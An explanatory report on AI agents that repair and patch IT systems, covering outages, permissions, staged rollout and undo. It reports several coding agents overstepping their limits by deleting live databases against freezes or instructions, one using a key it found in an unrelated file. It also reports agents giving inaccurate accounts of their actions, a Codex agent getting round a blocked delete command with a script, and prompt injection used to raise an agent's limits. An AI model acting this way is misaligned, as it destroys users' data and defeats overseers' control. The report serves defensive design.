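Microsoft's automatic measures also hid the early signs of trouble. Servers were failing in some regions before the outage began, but software compensated for each failure, so users barely noticed. buckleyPLANET recommends that companies check whether their monitoring alerts anyone when automation keeps fixing the same small fault. A repair agent could make this problem worse. If it restarts a server successfully every night for a month, the team may not learn that the server has a fault until the restarts stop working.

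When the gateway servers stopped responding, software moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Restarting servers didn't end the outage, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure on this scale.

A restarted server can fail again because programs usually retry when they get no answer. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. If it is down for ten minutes, 42,000 requests build up. If they waited in a queue, the server could use its spare capacity of 30 requests a second to clear them in about 23 minutes. But if each request comes from a different user, whose program retries every ten seconds, the server receives 4,200 requests a second, or 42 times what it can handle. A rule that restarts any unresponsive server will then keep restarting this one,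 which can't answer any requests while it restarts.

The normal rollback tools also couldn't quickly reverse the change because the defect was several months old, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Rolling back is easiest when the bad change is also the latest one. After three months, a server has received many other changes, and some of them may depend on the old one.

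Engineers had to write a new update that reverted the faulty part of the code. They took groups of servers out of service, restarted them and brought them back, sometimes more than half a region at a time. If they had brought back only a few servers at once, the same backlog of traffic would probably have made them fail again.

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists two other failures from the following day with similar mechanisms. The US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures after about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated its communications network. The leading explanation was that a new router in Arkansas had triggered them. At Workday, whose software handles payroll for other companies, a disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left their data inconsistent. The bank and NSA outages followed within days, but Hochstein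 found explicit reports of security patching only for the NSA.

An AI agent might handle such a failure better than a fixed rule, because it could notice that the third restart had failed the same way as the first two and stop trying. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since no agent in SREGym fully diagnosed the self-sustaining overloads.

People found the Microsoft outage hard to understand too. Microsoft took three hours from the official start to work out where the extra load was coming from. While it was still restoring service, it blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity, but its later reports blamed the July defect instead. An agent that acts within minutes may have to choose a repair based on an explanation that turns out to be wrong. Limiting incoming traffic first would be safer, because this helps with most overloads whatever their cause, and users can try again later.

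### Several agents on the same systems

Agents can also cause a failure together through actions that would be harmless alone. For example, a database cluster might have five servers and need three to keep working. A patching agent checks that all five are running and restarts two. At the same moment, a repair agent makes the same check and restarts a third server that has become slow. Either action alone would leave enough servers running, but together they leave only two, and the database stops. Neither agent's check showed what the other was about to do.

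Agents with different goals can also keep undoing each other's work. Suppose one agent adds servers whenever average use exceeds 70%, and another saves money by removing servers whenever average use falls below 60%. If ten servers are running at 72%, the first agent adds three. Use falls to 55%, so the second agent removes three, and the cycle starts again. Each change may briefly interrupt the service, but each agent's log, read alone, would show only reasonable decisions.

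The Microsoft outage involved a similar combination of ordinary software and planned work. Maintenance reduced the gateway's capacity, and an automatic system moved Teams traffic to it. Microsoft considers both normal, even during peak use. If separate agents had made those two decisions, a review of either decision alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Exchanging messages may not prevent such failures, since the agents in CalBench could message each other and still caused unnecessary disruption. For the database cluster, a simple reservation system would be enough. An agent would have to reserve a server in a shared record before restarting it, and the system would reject any reservation that left fewer than three servers running. The patching agent would reserve two, and the repair agent would have to wait. This would not have prevented the Microsoft outage, because the system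 would have counted each server at its normal capacity, and no one knew that the July defect had reduced it.

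## Permissions and destructive actions

A reservation system can protect a database cluster only if the agents have no other way to restart a server. An agent that also has an administrator's password can bypass the system and restart a server directly. An agent's capabilities depend on every permission it can obtain, including those nobody meant to give it.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

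An agent that an employee starts on her computer may inherit her session. She has already signed in to the company's systems, so they treat the agent's commands as hers. Coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer, often work this way.

An agent may also use a stored key, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Engineers save keys in files so that scheduled jobs can run when nobody is signed in. A key usually works for anyone who has it, so an agent that can read the file can use the key, even if an engineer created it for another purpose.

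Alternatively, the company can create a separate account for the agent. The agent's actions then appear in the logs under its own name, and an administrator can disable it without locking out an employee. Organisations are still working out how to do this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project on the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the draft, they asked how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

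Letting an agent inherit an employee's permissions is risky because companies often give people more permissions than their daily work requires and trust them not to misuse the dangerous ones. A senior engineer may have had permission for ten years to delete the customer database and never done so. If a repair seemed to require deleting it, she would ask a colleague first, but an agent with her permissions may treat the deletion as one more way to clear an error.

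Speed also makes a permission much more dangerous when an agent has it, even if the agent is as careful as a human engineer. Suppose an engineer makes 20 changes a day and an agent makes 2,000, and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something important. In a year of 250 working days, the engineer makes 5,000 changes and the agent makes 500,000. The engineer would cause such a loss about once in 200 years, and the agent about once every two years.

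### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

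The agent was working on the development version of the application, where programmers try out changes, but it could also reach the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that NDTV reproduces and wrote that it "should never be possible". Masad and Lemkin agree on the central facts, though the details of the freeze come from Lemkin.

The agent's messages indicated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had relied on the messages, he might have given up on recoverable data. That weekend, Replit began separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now connects to the development database, while the published application uses a different one.

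### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

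Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Neither account explains how the engineers restored the service.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible, because the Financial Times describes what the agent did and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Amazon's published replies don't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Either a better choice by the agent or narrower permissions from the person who set them up would have prevented the outage. Amazon says the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. The same permissions would indeed have let an engineer delete the environment, but that doesn't show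 that an engineer would have done so.

Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in at least two outages engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

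The accounts conflict more over the other outage, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are consistent only if an internal failure doesn't count as affecting AWS.

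AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says this is hard to reconcile with simple user error. But the requirement is weak evidence against Amazon, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, makes the stronger criticism that Amazon presses its staff to use AI tools and then blames them for not supervising the tools properly.

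In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that before one of several outages of its shopping site, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Limiting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer took the action. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

### A course platform, reported in March 2026

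Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the database behind the club's course website. He managed the website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list.

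Grigorev wanted to set up a second website. To save money, he put it in the same Terraform project as the first, although Claude Code had recommended a separate one. He was using a new laptop and had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, and it began creating them while Grigorev was still wondering why there were so many. He stopped it and told it to remove only the new resources and leave the live website alone.

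He then copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop, and Claude Code unpacked it into the folder in use. Terraform's list now contained the live website. The agent proposed running "destroy" instead of deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev, who had not noticed that the state file had changed, agreed. The command deleted the database along with its automatic backups. In his post, quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, he puts the loss at 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

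AWS had kept a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. He had to buy a more expensive support plan before he could report the problem. AWS then took 24 hours to make the copy available, and the website returned to normal.

Grigorev's own account is the only detailed one. He takes most of the blame, which makes it more credible than if he had blamed only the tool. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop.

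Incident databases are a less reliable guide to such cases. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* doesn't mention that AWS restored the data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records Amazon's objections to the Kiro story, but its automatic classification still lists AI as the main cause. Counts based on these entries may overstate both permanent losses and the role of AI.

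### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, which is used to test changes before release. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found some credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

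The agent found a key for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. With a single request, in nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database.

Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

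Railway then recovered the missing data from backups it keeps at another site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). If so, most of the outage passed before the two were in contact, although Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion.

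Railway confirms much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent used a key stored on the customer's machine and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Crane says that every Railway key had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Only Crane describes what the agent was doing before it sent the request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

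### Why a confession is poor evidence

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this reply as the agent's own testimony. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar reply, attributing the deletion to panic.

Neither reply is good evidence of why the agent acted. A language model answers such a question by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation, which by then includes the deletion and an angry user. It can reread the commands it sent, but not the computation that led it to choose them. The explanation about staging may be correct, but the model could have written it even if it were not. The Replit agent's messages were also wrong about the rollback, a simpler matter that Lemkin could check himself.

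A log of the files the agent read and the commands it ran would be much better evidence. It can show that the PocketOS agent used a key from an unrelated file, and an engineer can prevent that without knowing why the agent did it.

### What carries over to repair and patching agents

These were all coding agents, which usually don't need access to live systems, so Replit could cut its agent off from live data without making it much less useful. A repair agent has to change live systems, and a patching agent has to reach the whole fleet, so companies must restrict what these agents can do there. A repair agent may need to restart a service or roll back an update, but it seldom needs to delete a database. A patching agent needs to install approved patches and schedule restarts, but not to create administrator accounts or switch off backups.

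Repair agents will also face the choice attributed to Kiro. Deleting and recreating a server is a standard repair if the server holds no data of its own, and is often quicker than finding out what went wrong. The same repair on a database server can destroy years of records. An agent that has seen the method work many times on servers without data might apply it to a database server.

Repair agents may also find more stored keys than coding agents. A wrong or expired key is a common reason one service loses contact with another, so an agent looking for the fault has good reason to read the files where engineers keep keys. If one of those files contains a key to the control plane, the agent could reach every machine in the fleet.

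### Limits that the model cannot override

In three of the four cases, the users had told the agent what not to do. Lemkin had a freeze in place, Grigorev had told Claude Code to leave the live website alone, and PocketOS had written safety rules for its project. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits. A database can block a deletion regardless of what the model decides if the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete. AWS already blocks some of its repair agent's deletions in a similar way.

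Blocking particular commands is less effective than withholding deletion rights from the agent's account. A filter has to anticipate every way of deleting a file, but without deletion rights every attempt fails. Grigorev gives a second-hand example, from a post about a user who had blocked a common command for deleting files. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a short program that deleted them anyway.

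The table estimates what four other controls would have done in each case.

| Control | Replit | Kiro | Course platform | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity with few permissions | Prevented the deletion, if it had no access to live data | Prevented it, if it had no right to delete | Prevented it, if it could not delete the database | Prevented it only if the agent could not use other keys |
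| Short-lived keys | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Prevented it, if the key had expired |
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | Prevented it | Unknown | Prevented it, if the new website had its own | Prevented it, if the agent could not find a live key |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Made recovery more certain | Unknown | Made recovery faster | Made recovery faster |

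A separate identity lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who uses it has. But this achieves little if the agent runs on her laptop, where it can find her keys. The company should also run the agent on a machine that holds only the keys the agent needs.

Least privilege has to cover both where a key works and what it can do. Abdelwahab describes Railway keys that are limited by where they work, to an account, a workspace or a project. A project key can be limited further to one environment, such as staging. If Crane had needed to manage the live website's addresses, a key limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete its database. He asks for keys that are also limited to particular operations, so that a key for web addresses could do nothing else.

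Keys that expire quickly are less dangerous when left in forgotten files. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses such keys and doesn't leave them on the user's disk. An agent could still misuse a key before it expires, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

Deleting the database or its volume also deleted the ordinary backups of both the course platform and PocketOS, or made them appear to be gone. Both recovered because their cloud providers had kept other copies that neither customer knew about. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. But he still uses the same AWS account, so an agent with all his permissions could delete that copy too. A second account to which the agent has no key would be a safer place for it.

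### Separating reading from writing

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that divides authority among four agents. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. It can send the Probe to look at the system with read-only commands, or the Executor to change something. The Executor can run only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and the system logs its actions. The fourth agent, the Compressor, condenses the results for the Observer.

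This combines a fixed limit, the list of approved commands, with the judgement of the Observer, a language model that decides when there is enough evidence to make a change. If the Observer misdiagnoses the fault, it can still send the Executor to carry out the wrong repair, as long as the command is on the list.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, one of the earlier benchmarks that Clark and colleagues criticise. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed 58.1% of the tasks. Stratus completed 43.0% with the same model, and the benchmark's own simple agent completed 14.7%. Of the 13 tasks that required a repair, AOI completed seven, Stratus three and the simple agent one.

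With a small open model, Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, but averaged 38.6% per attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to a live service, because a failed first repair may already have done damage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the restrictions made the agents more capable. They think Stratus sometimes damaged the system by attempting a repair too early, while AOI had to gather evidence first. This is plausible, but AOI also stores and condenses information differently from Stratus, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from separating reading and writing. Using a stronger model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired ten of the 13 faults with the simple agent, which lacked AOI's restrictions.

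The tests measured how many tasks the agents completed and did not count the harmful commands that the restrictions blocked. One published example suggests that the list of approved commands is not very strict. A storage setting was missing, so several databases couldn't start. AOI restored the setting, deleted the databases' pending requests for storage and restarted the services, and the application recovered after 19 minutes. Deleting the requests was safe because none of them had yet obtained any storage. The same deletion could destroy data if a database were already using its storage, so whether a command is safe to approve also depends on what it will affect.

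### Whether tight permissions defeat the purpose

Nobody can list in advance every permission that a repair agent will need for an unfamiliar fault. In Takayama's test, AWS's agent could not repair a missing network rule because it had not been given the permission it needed. If an engineer has to be woken to finish the repair, the agent may seem of little use.

Restrictions also take effort to maintain. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user calls separate databases annoying while an application is changing quickly. Another suggests having Replit's agent write a script that copies the development data into the live database. This would save time but also give the agent a new way to overwrite live data. Grigorev considers separate cloud accounts excessive for a project he runs alone, though he would use them with a larger team.

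A company can keep much of the benefit of broad permissions by restricting only the few most destructive actions. As an invented example, suppose broad permissions let an agent repair 20 faults a year, each an hour sooner than an engineer could, but also cause one 30-hour outage every two years. The company saves 20 hours a year and loses 15, which is a net gain if every hour counts equally and no data is lost. If only one of the 20 repairs requires a deletion, a company that forbids deletions still saves 19 hours a year. It also loses almost no time to long outages if deletions cause all of them.

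Much of the work is investigation, and an agent can do most of it with read-only access. That access may expose personal data or keys in logs and settings, but it doesn't let the agent delete a database. For an unusual repair, an engineer can grant one extra permission for an hour. Some outages will last longer because the agent has to wait for that permission. A company might accept these delays for its customer database but give the agent more freedom on servers that can be rebuilt in ten minutes.

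## Staged rollout, automatic stops and undo

A patching agent needs permission to change every machine in the fleet, so limiting its permissions can't prevent it from installing a bad patch everywhere. The company can still make the agent start with a few machines and stop it before a bad patch reaches the rest.

### Changing a few machines first

Engineers call the first and smallest deployment ring the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure for online services, and it works much the same way for laptops. An administrator installs the patch on a first group of machines that resembles the rest of the fleet. After a wait, software compares them with a control group of similar, unpatched machines. The patch goes to the next ring if the patched machines are doing about as well, and the rollout stops if they are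 doing clearly worse.

The control group is necessary because a machine's health depends on much more than the patch. If a company patches its computers on Sunday and sees more errors on Monday, the cause may be a faulty patch or people returning to work. Google therefore considers it risky to compare the same machines before and after a change.

The company also has to measure the canary separately from the rest of the service. In Google's example, a faulty release receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. A shared system can also hide the fault. If the patched machines overload a database that the unpatched machines also use, both groups slow down and the comparison shows little difference. Google advises checking against fixed targets too, such as the share of requests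 that must succeed.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating fleets of Windows computers, has five preset rings. The table applies the presets' waiting times, and ring sizes from a separate Microsoft example, to a fleet of 20,000 computers.

| Ring | Days after release | Share of fleet | Machines in the ring | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ring 1 | 1 | 10% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
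| Ring 2 | 5 | 20% | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Ring 3 | 9 | 30% | 6,000 | 13,000 |
| Last | 10 | 35% | 7,000 | 20,000 |

The final step looks weak because users in Ring 3 have five days before the deadline for installing the patch, so many of its 6,000 machines may not have installed it when the last ring starts, one day after Ring 3. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups overview* also recommends the last ring for executives and specialised devices. Going last protects an executive's ordinary laptop more than it protects the only computer that controls a laboratory instrument, because no machine in the earlier rings resembles that computer.

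### How many machines and how long

If a fault affects a share p of all machines, and the canary has n machines chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is:

Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Each machine escapes the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Share affected (p) | Affected machines in a fleet of 20,000 | Canary of 100 | Canary of 1,000 | Canary of 3,000 |
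|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, if a patch causes a fault on a fraction p of machines, a canary group needs about 3/p machines to have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. A small canary group finds common faults and misses rare ones. This is often acceptable because a rare fault harms few machines, but it is less acceptable if those machines are the servers that run the payroll.

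A fault can appear on canary machines and still be hard to recognise. Suppose one laptop in 200 fails to start after a reboot, regardless of the patch. In a canary group of 3,000, that makes about 15 failures, and a patch fault that affects 0.1% of machines adds three. A control group of the same size might have 15 failures to the canary group's 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. An agent could help by reading the error reports from all 18 laptops and noticing that three failed in the same unusual way.

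The formula also assumes that the canary is a random sample. Suppose a patch crashes 1,000 old terminals in the company's warehouses, 5% of the fleet. A hundred machines chosen at random would almost certainly include at least one of them, but a thousand new laptops from the IT department would include none. Microsoft suggests filling the test ring with experienced IT users who have varied hardware, but they may never open the program that the payroll department uses all day. For larger Windows upgrades, Microsoft's *Windows updates API overview* describes a gradual rollout designed to include varied software as well as varied hardware early on.

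Waiting matters because many faults don't appear immediately. Suppose a fault affects 1% of machines, and each affected machine has a 10% chance of showing it on any given day. A canary group of 100 machines then has a 9.5% chance of revealing it after one day, 34% after five days and 54% after two weeks.

Other faults appear only after a specific event, such as a restart or the end-of-month accounts. Google notes that performance defects typically show only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night will probably miss them. A company can still patch on Sunday night if it lets the canary run through Monday's busiest hours before continuing the rollout. It can also create the conditions deliberately, for example by restarting some of the canary machines to reveal a bad setting that takes effect only after a restart.

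Long waits conflict with frequent changes. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can blur each other's results. A company that makes 20 changes a day then has at most 72 minutes for each. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect this to become a bottleneck as AI writes more code. They propose automated checks that assess a system's health faster. Such checks can shorten the wait for a common fault, but they can't detect a fault that appears only at the end of the month any earlier.

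### Limits that the agent cannot change

An agent that wrongly judges a patch to be safe and urgent will also see good reason to remove any limit that delays it. A limit that the agent can edit is therefore likely to fail when the company needs it. An attacker could also use prompt injection to get the limit raised, by planting an instruction in a log that the agent reads. People should set the limits in a separate system that the agent has no permission to configure.

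| Limit | Example | Who sets it | What the agent might do if it could change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour | 200 machines an hour | Fleet administrators | Send a patch it considers urgent to all 20,000 at once |
| Machines offline at once | Two of five database servers | The team that runs the database | Allow a third restart to finish sooner, and stop the database |
| Automatic stop | Pause if 5% of machines reverse the update | Fleet administrators, before the rollout | Explain the failures away and raise the threshold |
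| Maintenance window | Sunday, two to four in the morning | The service's owners, after consulting its users | Declare an emergency at noon on payday |
| Halt switch | One command that blocks all agents | Senior operations staff, who let on-call engineers use it | Turn itself back on to finish a repair |

van der Woude, in *Getting familiar with the Windows Update for Business deployment service*, describes two settings that limit the rate of an upgrade: how many devices receive the offer together, and how long the service waits before the next group. At 200 machines an hour, an error that someone stops after 30 minutes reaches 100 machines, compared with 6,000 at 200 a minute. The cost is that patching 20,000 machines takes 100 hours, or just over four days.

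Stopping a rollout can also be slow. Microsoft warns that a pause in Autopatch can take up to eight hours to reach devices, because they check for new instructions only from time to time. A rollout that continued at 200 machines an hour would deliver the bad patch to another 1,600 in that time. This is a good reason to leave days between rings instead of hours. A pause on a ring also expires after at most 35 days, according to Microsoft's *Update rings for Windows 10 and later policy in Intune*. The devices then look for updates again, so an administrator has to renew the pause if the patch is still faulty.

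An automatic stop can halt a rollout before a person notices the problem. Microsoft's *Manage monitoring rules using Windows Autopatch* explains that a rule consists of a signal, a threshold and an action. Its sample rule pauses the deployment when 5% of devices have rolled back the update. Such a rule would miss the rare fault in the canary of 3,000, because it would need 150 rollbacks and the fault affects about three machines. It might also miss a serious fault, because a computer that can't start may be unable to report anything. A safer rule would also count machines that stop reporting after the update. Microsoft documents these rules for major upgrades to Windows 10, so companies shouldn't assume that the rules will stop a bad monthly security patch.

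Google enforces several of these limits through a single system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a repair agent, AI Operator, that can't change a live system directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate control system, Actus, which simulates the action, checks that it concerns an open incident and looks for conflicts with other actions. If the risk is unusually high, Actus requests an engineer's approval for an action that the agent could normally take alone. For example, taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless at night but dangerous when demand peaks.

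Actus also has what Google calls the "Red Button". Engineers can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' right to act without approval across the fleet. The switch is outside the agent, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

Halting an agent partway through a job can cause new problems. If an agent has taken two servers out of a cluster and is halted before it returns them, the cluster stays two servers short until someone puts them back. Engineers have to decide in advance which steps to finish and which to reverse after a halt. They also need a way to reach the stop switch when the ordinary control plane is down, as parts of Intune were for some administrators during the Microsoft 365 outage.

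Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no figures for how often Actus stopped a harmful action. Their account is good evidence of how Google designed these controls, but weaker evidence of how much harm they prevent.

### How Stratus reverses a failed repair

Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026) states that a pause stops a release from reaching more devices but doesn't remove it from those that have already installed it. A company needs some form of undo to repair those devices.

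In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built undo into the repair agent that later had the best repair rate on SREGym. Stratus consists of four agents. The detection agent establishes what is failing and the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, both with read-only access. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses it if it fails. A state machine, a fixed set of rules about which step may follow which, controls which agent runs next, so the language model can't skip the undo if it chooses a bad repair.

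Stratus needs a way to tell whether a repair has made things worse. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system's state s as:

μ(s) = w₁ × |A| + w₂ × |V| + w₃ × |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each kind of problem matters. A system that is completely down has infinite severity.

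The mitigation agent makes its changes in transactions, groups of up to 20 commands that Stratus either keeps or reverses as a whole. Before a transaction, it records the state of the system. It then runs the commands and measures the severity again. If the system is still up and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee Transactional No-Regression:

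μ(s) ≤ μ(s₀) for every state s that is visible outside a transaction

Here s₀ is the state in which Stratus first detected the failure. The proof covers each possible step. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that Stratus keeps doesn't raise the severity, and a transaction that it reverses returns the system to its previous state. So no sequence of these steps can end with a higher severity than s₀ had.

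In one of the paper's examples, the severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, it rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. These increases don't break the guarantee, because they happen inside a transaction and the guarantee limits severity only between repairs, but customers would still notice them.

It also rests on three assumptions:

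- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each transaction has a maximum length.

Stratus can enforce the first among its own agents, but a real company also has engineers, a patching agent and software that adds or removes servers. If any of them makes a change during a transaction, undo may erase it or fail to restore the recorded state. The proof also assumes the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading, but a real fault may spread during that time.

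Exact undo is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Stratus keeps a list of its changes and reverses the latest one first. It blocks some destructive commands, and it can move a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

### One repair, tried twice

In one test problem, a hotel-booking application has lost its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes should create. Six databases are waiting for disks, and all 117 test requests fail.

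Stratus first looked for the fault in the connection between the website and Consul, the directory the application's services use to find one another. It changed nothing and reported that it had finished, but an automatic check rejected this. It then found that one database needed a storage class called geo-storage that didn't exist, so it created one. But it specified a kind of Amazon disk that the test system couldn't supply, so the database kept waiting, and further checks failed.

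The undo agent found one change on its list and deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change the disk type of an existing storage class, so an attempt to create geo-storage correctly would have produced an error if the wrong one had still been in place.

For the second attempt, the mitigation agent received notes from the first. Undo had cleaned up the system, but the notes still contained the mistaken diagnosis that Consul was at fault, so the agent restarted Consul unnecessarily. The agent then listed the existing storage classes, saw which disk type they used, and created geo-storage and the five other missing classes with that type. After a five-minute wait, all 117 requests succeeded.

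Stratus removed the wrong storage class because the repair had failed. The formal rule might have let it stay, since it doesn't seem to have raised the severity. In practice, Stratus undoes more than the rule requires, which is sensible because a useless change can still interfere with the next repair.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Stratus with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench.

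| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 repaired (15.4%) | 2 repaired (11.1%) |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 repaired (23.1%) | 9 repaired (50%) |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 repaired (69.2%) | 9 repaired (50%) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt. The full version was also faster, averaging 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with about 20 without undo. On ITBench, where restarts alone can clear many of the faults, undo did not change the number of repairs. The AIOpsLab result is more relevant to faults that a restart doesn't fix, such as a wrong setting.

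The test had only 13 problems, and the success rate varied with how random the model's answers were set to be. With undo, Stratus repaired 69.2% of the problems at the least random setting and between 33% and 56% at four others, which is still more than the 23.1% without undo. Undo also didn't make up for a weak model. With GPT-4o-mini or Meta's Llama 3.3, Stratus repaired only three of the 13 problems, even though it could still undo and retry.

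All of this comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists only benchmark results for Stratus. Several other repair agents have reportedly been used in live services, but every report comes from the company that built the agent, and the review found no independent replication.

### What undo cannot restore

An agent can reverse a deletion only if a copy exists. Even then, restoring it loses whatever people entered since the copy was made. If an agent damages a database at five o'clock and the last copy dates from noon, the company loses five hours of orders unless it can reconstruct them from other records.

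An agent cannot take back an email that someone has read or a payment that has left the bank. It can send a correction or ask for a refund, but these are new actions that may go wrong too.

Changes to the format of stored data are easier to overlook. Suppose an update to a shop's software begins to record prices in cents instead of dollars. If an agent that doesn't know about the change rolls the software back to fix a short outage, the old version will read 1999 as $1,999 instead of $19.99, and thousands of prices may be wrong. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats, and only later one that writes the new format, so that they can safely go back one version.

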